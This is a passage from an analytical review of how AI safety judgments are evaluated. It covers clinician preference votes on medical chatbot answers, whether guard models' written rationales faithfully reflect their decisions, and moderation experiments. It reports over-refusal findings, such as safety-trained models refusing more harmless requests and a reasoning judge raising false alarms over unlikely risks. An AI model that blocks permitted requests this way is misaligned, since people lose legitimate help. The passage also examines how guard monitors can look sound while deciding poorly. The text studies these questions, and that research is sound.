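Model A is safer on both hard and easy cases, so clinicians who prefer it are right. It looks worse overall only because it gets most of the hard cases. The gap in the actual data may still reflect a difference in safety, but finding out would require comparing the two models on cases that both answered. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say their figures for each model are descriptive, not a controlled comparison.

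### Individual votes

Comparing each clinician's vote with their own ratings of the same two answers avoids this problem, because both answers respond to the same case. The researchers did this for 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of all the votes. They calculated how often clinicians rated the chosen answer worse than the rejected one (the *safety contradiction rate*) and how often clinicians rated it no better (the *safety non-informativeness rate*). On harmlessness, the rates were 4.0% and 46.0%.

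The second rate includes the first, so subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties, where the clinician gave both answers the same score:

| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen answer rated higher | Same score | Chosen answer rated lower | Votes for the higher-rated answer, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
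| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Clinical reasoning is the criterion closest to a rationale, and its results look much like the others.

The researchers emphasise the 46% and correctly conclude that a large share of votes carry no positive information about safety. But in nearly all of those votes, the clinician had rated both answers equally harmful, which is common on a five-point scale. When clinicians did rate one answer as less harmful, they voted for it 93% of the time.

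Suppose 60% of answers score +2 on harmlessness, 20% score +1, 10% score 0, and 5% score each of −1 and −2. Even if the two scores in a pair were independent, they would match 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 41.5% of the time. So a tie rate of 42% is about what we would expect if most answers are good and the scale is short.

Ties are more worrying when both answers are dangerous. If both score −2 for harmlessness, the vote still counts one of them as the winner. If both score +2, the clinician has to choose on other grounds, and clarity is a good one. The published rates combine these two situations. Separating them would show how often the winner of a tied pair was dangerous and how often both answers were safe.

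The researchers also found that in 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available safety criterion. In the other 80%, it was better on at least one criterion but could still be worse on others. For example, it could handle uncertainty better but be more harmful.

### One clinician, two judgments

The 93% agreement may be too high because the same clinicians gave both the votes and the ratings. Because of the halo effect, a clinician who prefers an answer may also rate it as safer, whether or not it is.

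Other data from the same platform are at least compatible with this. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, calculated how much higher clinicians rated the answers they chose than the ones they rejected:

| Criterion | Average lead of the chosen answer, in points |
|---|---|
| Relevance and completeness | 1.05 |
| Clarity | 0.87 |
| Alignment with guidelines | 0.84 |
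| Logical reasoning | 0.77 |
| Harmlessness | 0.76 |
| Contextual awareness | 0.74 |
| Question comprehension | 0.68 |
| Communication | 0.66 |
| Fairness | 0.48 |

The chosen answers score higher on all nine criteria, even fairness, which many medical questions hardly involve. As with AgentAuditor's ratings, this could be a halo effect, or the chosen answers could really be better on every criterion.

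One way to tell would be to compare one clinician's votes with another's safety ratings of the same answers. The match would probably be well below 93%, because clinicians don't agree very closely even on the votes. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared the votes of each of 204 clinicians with the consensus of the others and found an average kappa of 0.32. When they excluded ties, the average rose to 0.54 among the 156 clinicians who had enough votes left.

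Those figures also show that MOOVE lets clinicians declare a tie, an option *Preferred, Not Safer* doesn't discuss. If the researchers left ties out of the 5,168 comparisons, only pairs where clinicians saw a clear difference would remain, and their votes and ratings would agree more often.

The short scale makes votes look less informative about safety than they are, while the halo effect and any missing ties make them look more informative.

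LLM judges do worse on this point. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built one to stand in for the clinicians, and the answers it chose scored only 0.03 points higher on harmlessness than those it rejected, compared with a difference of 0.76 points for the clinicians. The judge's differences on reasoning and completeness were about ten times larger than its difference on harmlessness. The researchers warn against using it to decide whether a model is harmless enough to deploy.

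### What predicts a vote

The researchers then asked which features of the answers best predicted the votes. They divided the features into three groups: safety (ratings for accuracy and harmlessness), surface (length and ratings for clarity and completeness), and behaviour (whether an answer refused to help or escalated the case to someone else). For each group, they fitted a logistic model, which uses the differences between two answers to estimate the probability that the clinician will choose one over the other.

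They measured each model's success with McFadden's *pseudo-R²*:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features) / (log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the votes the clinicians cast. Without any features, the model can do little better than give each answer a 50% chance. A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the features don't improve on this, and 1 would mean that the model gave every vote cast a 100% chance.

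Pseudo-R² is hard to picture, but it converts into the typical probability that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice:

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Safety | 0.551 | 73% |
| Surface | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

(The typical probability is the geometric mean, assuming a 50% chance without features.)

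When the researchers add up the pseudo-R² values for the three groups, surface features account for 51.6% of the total and safety for 48.3%. The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does.

However, the two groups overlap heavily. The pseudo-R² values for safety ratings and surface features sum to 1.139 when each group is modeled separately, but the two groups together reach only 0.731, so they share about 0.41. Adding surface features to safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding safety ratings to surface features raises it by 0.143. So the answer that clinicians rated safer was usually also longer, or the one they found clearer and more complete. Splitting the overlap equally, as the Shapley value does, gives surface features 53% and safety ratings 47%, so the researchers' split is about right arithmetically.

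The "surface feature" labels are harder to defend, because completeness and clarity bear directly on quality and only length does not. Suppose one answer about a painkiller mentions that it is dangerous with the patient's blood thinner, and the other doesn't. A clinician who votes for the first because it is more complete is voting for safety, but this analysis would attribute part of that vote to surface features. Clarity can matter too, as when a nurse has to follow dosing instructions on a night shift.

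Completeness may account for much of the surface group's success, since chosen answers had their biggest lead on that criterion in Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' data. The safety group leaves out clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty, though the researchers treat both as safety criteria when they look for contradictions. The groups differ by only 0.037, so moving one or two features between groups could easily reverse the result.

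Noise in the ratings could also make the safety group a weaker predictor of votes. Clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about fairness or awareness of context, and less reliable ratings can't predict votes as well.

The researchers repeated the analysis for each specialty with at least 100 comparisons. Surface features had the larger share in every specialty they list, from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. They take this as evidence that expertise doesn't protect clinicians against fluent writing. But the study still counts completeness as a surface feature, and it has no non-experts for comparison, so laypeople might be far more easily swayed by style.

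Refusal and escalation barely predicted clinicians' votes, which the researchers interpret as evidence that clinicians weren't simply rewarding caution. But both were rare. If only a few answers in a hundred are refusals, they can't explain many votes, even if clinicians feel strongly about them. Looking only at pairs where one answer was a refusal would be a better test.

### Long cases and long answers

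The researchers found that winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones, and they call this a verbosity bias. They also split the data by the length of the case description and by the length of the answer:

| | Short cases | Long cases | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on accuracy | 23.7% | 38.7% | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Failed on harmlessness | 22.0% | 36.9% | 22.6% | 49.7% |
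| Escalated | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Refused | 1.6% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Taken at face value, these results are worrying. Longer cases led to many more failures, but models hardly became more cautious. Clinicians also preferred the longer answers, even though those failed more often.

The numbers are inconsistent, however. However the answers are divided, the overall escalation rate must lie between the rates for the two groups. Dividing by case length puts it between 1.1% and 1.4%, while dividing by answer length puts it between 5.1% and 7.5%, so the two parts of the table must use different answers or different definitions. The failure rates are also inconsistent. Even the 22.0% for short cases is higher than the harmlessness failure rate of any single model in the paper's main table, and an average over the same ratings couldn't be higher than all of its parts. The direction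 of the effects may be right, but their size is doubtful.

These figures also don't show that clinicians chose longer answers over safer ones. Long answers may fail more often because they respond to long, complicated cases, where a short answer might have failed too. The table doesn't compare two answers to the same case, which would be needed to see whether the longer one tends to be less safe and still wins the vote.

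The relationship between case length and average harmlessness differed between specialties. For infectious diseases, average harmlessness fell from 1.58 on short cases to 0.22 on medium ones and −0.19 on long ones. For geriatrics, it rose from 1.04 on short cases to 1.25 on medium ones and 1.22 on long ones.

The models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate among short answers (a correlation of 0.62), but not among long ones (0.01). Perhaps clinicians check short answers carefully and judge long ones by their general impression, which would be a concern for long rationales too. But with only about a dozen models, the difference between the correlations could well be due to chance.

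### Reversing contradictory votes

The researchers propose a safety-adjusted ranking. When a clinician's vote contradicts their own ratings for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers give the win to the other answer. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several models change places. More conservative models tend to move up, and persuasive but clinically weaker ones tend to move down.

This is surprising because clinicians' votes rarely contradicted their ratings. They rated the chosen answer as more harmful in 4.0% of comparisons and as less accurate in 2.1%. Even if these comparisons never overlapped, only about 315 of the 5,168 votes (6%) would change sides.

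A few reversals can still reorder models that were nearly level. Suppose model A beats model B by 206 votes to 194. If the ratings contradict eight of A's wins and one of B's, reversing those nine votes puts B ahead by 201 to 199. But A's original lead was well within what chance would produce, so neither order is strong evidence of which model is better. The study's intervals overlap for neighbouring models, and a chart of ranks makes a swap between nearly level models look as important as any other swap.

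The reversals could also be concentrated on a few models. Each of the 12 models takes part in about 860 of the 5,168 comparisons on average. If 100 of the 315 reversals went against the same model, its win rate would drop by nearly 12 percentage points, which could move it several places. Such a drop would suggest that the model regularly wins votes with answers clinicians consider less safe. If the adjustment also covers votes outside the 5,168, there may have been more than 315 reversals. A count of reversals for each model would show which explanation is right.

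The researchers caution that the adjusted ranking depends on which cases each model faced and isn't a definitive ranking by safety. It also shares a limitation of votes, because an answer can lose its win only if the clinician rated the other one as safer or more accurate. When two answers are equally dangerous, the vote still counts. This may happen often in difficult specialties. In pathology, 31.2% of answers failed on harmlessness, so about one pair in ten would contain two failures if failures were independent, and probably more if the same hard cases cause both models to fail.

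## Does a better rationale mean a better decision?

The clinicians on MOOVE rated the medical answers themselves, so a harmlessness score was already a judgment of the thing that mattered. Experts who rate a guard model's rationales are one step removed from it. What matters there is whether the guard blocks the right requests, which the experts may never have scored. To get from "experts rate these rationales higher" to "this system decides better", researchers need four premises:

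1. Raters detect soundness, so the rationales they rate higher really do have truer facts and better arguments.
2. The rationale reflects what produced the decision.
3. Sounder reasoning yields more correct decisions.
4. The gain holds on cases outside the sample that the experts rated.

Each premise can be only partly true, and each weakens the link between ratings and correct decisions. Suppose ratings correlate at 0.7 with the soundness of the text, the soundness of the text correlates at 0.7 with the soundness of the process behind the decision, and the soundness of that process correlates at 0.7 with correct decisions. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects ratings with decisions, the correlations multiply, so ratings correlate with correct decisions at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If each correlation is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.125.

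Better rationales and better decisions often have a common cause. A more capable model may both write better and decide better, so high ratings could help a company choose between two models even if the text played no part in the decisions. But the ratings wouldn't show that improving the text would improve the decisions. Researchers with reliable labels don't need to infer decision quality from ratings, because they can count correct decisions directly. The inference matters most when labels are missing or disputed.

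### What raters can catch

The direct way to test whether raters can tell if reasoning is sound is to plant known errors in rationales and count how many the raters catch. AgentAuditor's expert ratings can't replace this test because they record only how sound the reasoning appeared to the experts.

Two examples from the study of image guards by Wang and colleagues show the difficulty raters face. Both are Covid-19 memes with rationales from Thyme, a method that lets a model crop and enlarge a picture before deciding. One meme presents a bottle of bleach as medicine that kills the virus. In its rationale, Thyme mistakes the bleach for cough drops and calls the meme a benign political joke. In the other, Thyme mistakes a spray bottle for hand sanitizer but correctly labels the meme harmful.

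Both rationales read well. Someone who has only the text has no reason to doubt the one about cough drops, but someone who can see the picture will probably reject it immediately, if only because the label is wrong. The error in the hand sanitizer rationale is easier to miss because the label is right. Raters may be good at catching errors that lead to a wrong label and much worse at catching other errors.

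AgentAuditor's raters were very accurate when they labelled logs themselves, which is a good reason to trust them on gross errors. It is weaker evidence that they catch smaller errors in a rationale, because a rater can reach the right label by a single line of thought but has to attend to every line of someone else's rationale to check it.

### Comparing the rationale with the computation

Whether a rationale reflects what produced the decision depends on what happened inside the model. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) studied this in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* using *activation patching*. They ran a model on a question and stored its activations, the numbers it computes at each word and layer. Then they changed a few words in the question so that a different answer became correct, and ran the model again. They repeated this altered run many times, each time restoring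 one stored activation, and measured how far the original answer's probability recovered. This showed which parts of the computation mattered to the answer.

They made a second map for the explanation, which the model wrote after answering, and compared the two:

causal faithfulness = cosine similarity of (map for the answer, map for the explanation)

The score is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and around 0 if they are unrelated. For six versions of Google's Gemma 2 on three reasoning datasets, the score ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. Versions trained to follow instructions always scored higher than the corresponding raw versions.

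Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the explanations' plausibility and found that models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on ratings, though Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. The finding also compares different models, so it doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

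Admoni and colleagues (2025) compared explanations by the same model. The best and worst of five attempts differed widely in how closely they matched the answer, but students found that nearly all the explanations they rated were plausible.

Faithfulness measures can also contradict each other. On commonsense questions, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma model scores 0.74 and the largest 0.15 on CC-SHAP, an older measure that compares only which input words mattered to the answer and to the explanation. Activation patching reverses the order, with scores of 0.25 and 0.37. A high score on either measure doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, because the explanation can draw on the same words as the answer and still say something false about them.

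### Guards that stop writing

A blunter test is to remove the written reasoning and see whether the decisions get worse. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, did roughly this with a guard called CoLaGuard. They first trained a model to write out its reasons before its labels, using the same 127,000 examples as GuardReasoner. They then replaced written steps in stages with latent ones, in which the model takes its own internal state as the next input instead of a word. The finished guard runs six latent steps and then outputs its labels.

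| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Writes reasons first | Average F1 | Milliseconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 83.77 | 4,408 |
| CoLaGuard, six latent steps | No | 83.78 | 342 |
| CoLaGuard, latent steps switched off | No | 80.92 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 75.55 | 111 |

The F1 averages cover ten tests on prompts and responses. CoLaGuard does as well as GuardReasoner without writing out any reasoning, so a guard doesn't need a written rationale to reach this level. GuardReasoner's decisions may still depend on the rationales it writes.

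Rationales may also have helped CoLaGuard during training. Even with its latent steps switched off, it beats Llama Guard 3 by more than five points. But the two guards learned from different examples, which may explain the lead. Comparing CoLaGuard with a guard trained only on the labels of the same 127,000 examples would show how much the rationales contributed.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes LR-Guard and its teacher, ARBITER. ARBITER writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, the best case for calling it unsafe, and a deliberation between them. LR-Guard replaces these texts with 32 trained slots, 8 for each case and 16 for the deliberation, and processes them in one pass. Its F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and within 1.5 points of it in all nine.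 LR-Guard was also about 19 times faster on single prompts.

To test whether the slots affect decisions, the researchers replaced the slots' contents with those from another prompt. The guard's confidence in the correct label rose on average when the two prompts shared that label and generally fell when their labels differed. So the slots influence the decision, but this doesn't show that the text LR-Guard later reconstructs from them accurately describes what they did.

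One annotator checked the reconstructed text for 100 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe:

| What the annotator checked | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The case for "safe" keeps the teacher's meaning | 89% |
| The case for "unsafe" keeps the teacher's meaning | 95% |
| The deliberation keeps the teacher's meaning | 84% |
| All three keep the teacher's meaning | 72% |
| The deliberation's conclusion matches LR-Guard's label | 85% |

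In 15 of the 100 cases, an auditor who asked for the reasoning would have received a deliberation that didn't support the guard's decision. Because the sample is small, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. Only one person annotated the cases, so we can't tell how much another annotator would have agreed.

The other four rows compare the reconstruction with ARBITER's text. ARBITER didn't make the decision, so high marks in those rows don't show why LR-Guard chose its label.

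### Accuracy without grounding

If sounder reasoning leads to more correct decisions, guards that describe their evidence accurately should get more labels right. Wang and colleagues tested this on four collections of memes. They used several methods to make a model write a rationale before its label, and scored the rationales in two ways.

The *visual evidence score* measures *grounding*, meaning whether the picture supports what the rationale says about it. A language model picks out the descriptive statements and splits them into small facts, such as "the man wears a hat". A second model looks at the picture and accepts or rejects each one:

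visual evidence score = (facts the picture supports) / (facts in the rationale)

If the picture supports seven facts out of ten, the rationale scores 70%. The score for a dataset is the average over its rationales.

The *safety attribution score* measures whether a rationale draws the right conclusion about harm from what it describes. Another language model judges this from the text alone, with instructions to assume that the visual description is true. It looks for three errors: inventing harm in a benign meme (over-flagging), explaining harm away (under-flagging), and blaming the wrong target or kind of harm for a correct "harmful" label (mis-attribution). The formula averages the three error rates:

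safety attribution score = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution) / 3

A model can have a high average score despite a serious weakness. One model scored 83.9 on memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, but its mis-attribution rate was 33%.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a simple prompt that tells a model to describe the meme, explain its reasoning and decide. Here are three cases where a more elaborate method raised the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters:

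| Method and dataset | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-CoT+, Covid-19 memes (Harm-C) | 60.5 → 72.6 | 69.1 → 59.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| MIND, Covid-19 memes (Harm-C) | 60.5 → 68.6 | 69.1 → 55.6 | 87.5 → 82.9 |
| DeepEyes, misogynous memes (MAMI) | 69.3 → 82.8 | 80.6 → 74.1 | 89.4 → 79.1 |

U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and then reasons about that description. MIND uses two debaters and a judge. DeepEyes trains the model to zoom in on parts of the picture.

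These cases are typical. With this model, six methods on four datasets give 24 comparisons, excluding a seventh method, ALARM, because its accuracies are identical for the small and large models, which may be a copying error. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24, and the visual evidence score fell in 20 of those 22. But the methods that gained the most accuracy didn't lose the most grounding. The correlation between the two changes is only about 0.17, so accuracy and grounding look largely unrelated rather than opposed.

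One reason may be that the visual evidence score counts every fact equally. The errors Wang and colleagues list include a bonnet mistaken for a Santa hat and a wrong number of replies under a post, neither of which has any bearing on harm. The score also penalises true statements that the picture doesn't support. One rationale correctly names Chris Barrie as the actor who plays Rimmer in the comedy *Red Dwarf*, but loses marks because the picture contains no credits. A score limited to the facts a decision depends on might track accuracy much better. The cough drops are an example of how one such fact can lead to the wrong label.

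The verifier may also be wrong. The procedure comes from FaithScore, which Jing and colleagues published in 2024, but Wang and colleagues run it with Qwen models and don't report comparing its answers with human judgments. In one of their examples, the picture was too blurred for them to read the captions, so they accepted the verifier's verdict. Random mistakes wouldn't produce a consistent ten-point drop, but the verifier might mark down some styles of description more than others.

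Wang and colleagues also tried to improve grounding directly. Their training method, TCG-RL, rewards a guard for correct labels and well-grounded rationales, with an extra reward when using visual tools improves the grounding. Here are the averages over the four datasets for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Accuracy | Visual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 75.4 |
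| Thyme | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| TCG-RL without the extra reward for tools | 72.3 | 86.7 |
| Full TCG-RL | 74.4 | 96.3 |

Thyme is over ten points more accurate than the simple prompt, but its grounding is no better. Full TCG-RL scores almost 20 points higher than Thyme on grounding, with practically the same accuracy. Between the two versions of TCG-RL, however, the better-grounded one is two points more accurate. So grounding may help a little, but guards can clearly become more accurate without better grounding.

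The highest visual evidence scores also call for some caution, because training rewarded the guard for satisfying the same verifier that later scored it. A guard can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. For the bleach meme, the TCG-RL guard gives the right label and makes no visual mistakes, but its rationale refers to the bleach only as "a product".

### What reasoning did for AgentAuditor

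Luo and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that switches off parts of a system to see what each contributes. They used Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking, now an old model, to judge the logs in *R-Judge*. *Recall* is the share of unsafe logs that the system catches. The last two columns follow from the accuracy, recall and F1 that Luo and colleagues report:

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Unsafe logs missed, per 1,000 logs | False alarms, per 1,000 logs |
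|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.21 | 82.55 | 92 | 96 |
| With written reasoning | 77.84 | 89.60 | 55 | 167 |
| With similar labelled examples, no reasoning | 83.33 | 81.21 | 99 | 67 |
| With random labelled examples and reasoning | 82.80 | 92.66 | 39 | 133 |
| Full AgentAuditor | 96.10 | 96.31 | 19 | 20 |

Adding written reasoning alone made the model less accurate and more likely to flag logs as unsafe. Luo and colleagues think that without guidance, its reasoning focused on unlikely risks. The model missed 37 fewer unsafe logs but raised 71 more false alarms, so its decisions improved overall if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, as many safety teams would say it is.

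The full system was far more accurate, and experts rated its analyses higher. The labelled examples could have caused both improvements, so these results don't show that better reasoning produced the better verdicts. The examples come from the same dataset as the test logs, though not from the logs being tested, and the model wrote the reasoning for each one after seeing its correct label. Three such examples show the model how to lay out an analysis, which raters may like. They also show it what counts as safe or unsafe in this dataset, which raises accuracy.

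There is good evidence that AgentAuditor learns the standard a benchmark uses to label borderline cases. Luo and colleagues made two versions of another benchmark from the same logs, labelling borderline cases strictly in one and leniently in the other. AgentAuditor raised Gemini's accuracy from 68.0% to 91.3% on the strict version and from 82.6% to 91.4% on the lenient one. When a log has opposite labels in the two versions, the same argument can't lead to the right verdict in both. So at least part of the gain probably comes from learning each version's standard, which general reasoning skill can't supply.

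With similar examples that lacked reasoning, the model reached only 83.33%, nearly 13 points below the full system, so the reasoning in the examples evidently matters a great deal. But it may help by making the dataset's standard explicit, in which case the new rationale the model writes for each log might contribute little. Researchers could test this by keeping the examples and their reasoning but asking the model for only a label.

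The researchers could also have experts rate the analyses from every version in the ablation. If ratings are a guide to accuracy, the version with written reasoning alone should get low ratings. We can't tell from the existing ratings, because the experts saw only texts written with and without the full system, about logs from a different benchmark.

### Training on better reasoning

The best evidence that good reasoning improves decisions comes from training. Kumarage and colleagues trained two small models on policy-based reasoning from their AIDSAFE system. LLM judges had preferred this reasoning to a single model's. The models were Mistral 7B, which had no prior safety training, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which did. The data contained 5,000 safety requests and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the researchers held back a tenth for evaluation. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary replies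 without reasoning.

| Test | Mistral: original | Mistral: replies only | Mistral: AIDSAFE | Qwen: original | Qwen: replies only | Qwen: AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, BeaverTails | 76.0% | 79.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe replies, WildChat | 31.0% | 33.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
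| Harmless requests not refused | 98.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.5% |

(Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.)

The gains in safety are large, especially for Mistral, but Qwen's needless refusals rose from 0.8% to 6.4% and its general knowledge score fell by 15 points. Training on replies alone lowered that score even more.

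The ordinary replies came from existing datasets, while the AIDSAFE system wrote new replies along with its reasoning, so the new replies may account for some of the improvement. A closer comparison used reasoning and replies that a single model had written without AIDSAFE's rounds of correction. Models trained on this data were about as safe as those trained on AIDSAFE's, but they refused many more harmless requests. Kumarage and colleagues think these models learned a superficial version of the policies. This comparison probably comes closest to showing that better-rated reasoning leads to better decisions, although the replies differed as well as the reasoning.

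ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and it isn't very reliable. In Sai and colleagues' comparison of guard models, the same size of ShieldGemma averaged an F1 of only 57.6 at detecting harmful responses. Its errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 31% to 86%, but they make the smaller differences doubtful.

These results are about how learning from thousands of rationales changes a model's decisions on average. They don't show that, once a model is trained this way, its better rationales come with better decisions.

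### Beyond the rated sample

AIDSAFE's results also give limited evidence that a gain can carry over to new cases. Mistral improved most on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, even though the training requests came from BeaverTails. But Kumarage and colleagues chose the 200 WildChat prompts that a moderation system had scored highest, so most were probably plainly harmful. Borderline requests, where careful reasoning should help most, may have been rare among them.

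LR-Guard shows that a model's decisions can get much worse on unfamiliar data while its reasoning still looks much the same. One version, trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, wrongly flagged 6% of the safe test prompts from that dataset and 40% of the safe prompts from another, AEGIS 2.0. The similarity between its reconstructed reasoning and the teacher's fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. The two datasets may label similar prompts differently, which would account for some of the false alarms. But a company that moves a guard to a new product faces the same problem, because the new product will have its own policy.

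When unsafe cases are rarer, a larger share of a guard's "unsafe" verdicts will be wrong, even if it recognises safe and unsafe cases as well as before. About 53% of the logs in AgentAuditor's ablation were unsafe. The full system missed 3.7% of those and wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe ones, so fewer than one in 25 of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. Suppose a company uses it on 1,000 logs, of which only 10 are unsafe. It would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 41 of the 990 safe logs, so four out of five "unsafe" verdicts would be wrong. Moderators at this company would mostly be reading rationales for wrong verdicts, while experts rating a sample from the ablation's test set would have seen very few of these.

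## Whether a rationale helps or misleads its reader

Moderators who see mostly wrong verdicts need rationales that help them notice the mistakes. Researchers can ask experts whether a rationale would help, which gives its *rated usefulness*, or test whether people decide better with it than without it, which gives its *measured usefulness*. Rating is much faster, because one expert can rate a rationale in a minute or two. But the rating is a prediction of how readers will behave, and it may be wrong even if the expert understood the rationale.

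### The basic experiment

To measure how useful a rationale is, researchers give the same cases to three groups of people. One group gets no help from the model, another sees only the model's decision, and the third sees the decision and its rationale. Everyone then makes their own decision, which the researchers compare with a known correct answer. People may follow the model's decision without seeing any argument for it, so researchers need the second group to tell whether the decision or the rationale changed people's minds.

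Researchers also need separate scores for the cases where the model is right and the cases where it is wrong. Suppose moderators review 100 requests, of which a guard model has labelled 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly:

| What the moderators see | Correct when the guard is right | Correct when the guard is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% |
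| The guard's decision | 64 of 80 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 75% |
| The decision and its rationale | 68 of 80 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 75% |

The rationales make moderators agree with the guard more often, whether it is right or wrong. This effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy. If the company employs moderators to catch the guard's errors, the rationales do harm, because moderators catch 15 errors without them and only 7 with them.

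Overall accuracy also depends on how often the guard is right. At the same rates, moderators with rationales would be correct 82.5% of the time if the guard were right in 95% of cases, but 65% if it were right in 60%. Unaided moderators would be correct 75% of the time either way. So a company could test its rationales on easy cases, find that they help, and then use them on hard cases where they make decisions worse.

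### Experts' ratings of moderation rationales

Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, measured only how useful experts found models' explanations. They collected posts that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and had three language models explain why a moderator might censor each one. Five experts on censorship and language technology rated the explanations, with two experts covering each country. They judged 45 explanations per country, 15 from each model, without knowing which model had written which.

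The experts judged preference, fluency and helpfulness. Preference was a ranking, though the paper calls it a "rating". For each post, an expert had to mark one explanation as the highest preference, one as medium and one as the lowest, with no ties. They scored fluency (correct grammar) and helpfulness (how much the explanation helps a moderator understand what is harmful about the post) on Likert scales from 1 to 5.

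| Model | Place in the overall ranking | Average fluency | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | First | 3.74 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Second | 3.74 | 3.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | Third | 3.57 | 3.64 |

The experts' order of preference is the exact reverse of their helpfulness scores. This probably doesn't mean much, since only 0.09 points separate the most and least helpful models. There may also be fewer scores than the design suggests. Two experts scoring 15 explanations would give 30 scores per model in each country, but averages such as 3.39 and 3.94 can't come from 30 whole numbers, while all the country averages could come from 18.

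Yadav and colleagues conclude that Aya-23 can be "a decent helper for a content moderator". The study doesn't support this, because nobody in it made moderation decisions, with or without an explanation. There were also no wrong decisions to catch, since Twitter had withheld every post and the prompt asked the models to explain why. Moderators also see posts that should stay up, and a model that can always find a reason for censorship may be a bad helper with those. Nor could the experts check the explanations against the real reasons for the censorship, which platforms and governments often keep hidden.

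Elsewhere the paper is more cautious, calling the explanations "only about 72% helpful" on average. That figure appears to be an average score of about 3.6 divided by 5, not the share of explanations that helped. Because the scale starts at 1, a score of 3.6 is about 65% of the way up. The scores show that experts found the explanations moderately useful for understanding why someone might have censored a post.

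### Reporting illegal posts in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires people who report an illegal post to explain why it is illegal. This is difficult without legal training. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can help and measured what people decided.

The 450 participants, all in Germany, went through an imitation social media feed of 12 posts. Ten posts were harmless and two broke German criminal law, for instance by inciting hatred. To report a post, participants had to choose the legal provision it violated and give their reasons. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no suggestion.

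Both groups with AI help got correct help on one of the illegal posts and incorrect help on the other. For the group with arguments on both sides, incorrect help meant that the arguments favoured the wrong provision. Here is how often each group chose the right one:

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

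Incorrect help lowered accuracy by 41 points among people who saw a single suggestion, but by only 8 points among people who saw arguments for and against. When the AI was right, people who saw a single suggestion were slightly more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. If we take both differences at face value, arguments for and against lead to a higher share of correct reports whenever the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. They also take longer. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with them and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

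Arguments on both sides helped most when the wrong provision was plausible, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. The odds of a correct choice were then 10.96 times as high. Sekwenz and colleagues report an advantage for all kinds of mistakes, but their statistical model implies practically none when the wrong provision had nothing to do with the post. For those mistakes, the model multiplies 10.96 by 0.07, giving about 0.8, where 1 means no difference. People could probably spot an irrelevant suggestion without counterarguments.

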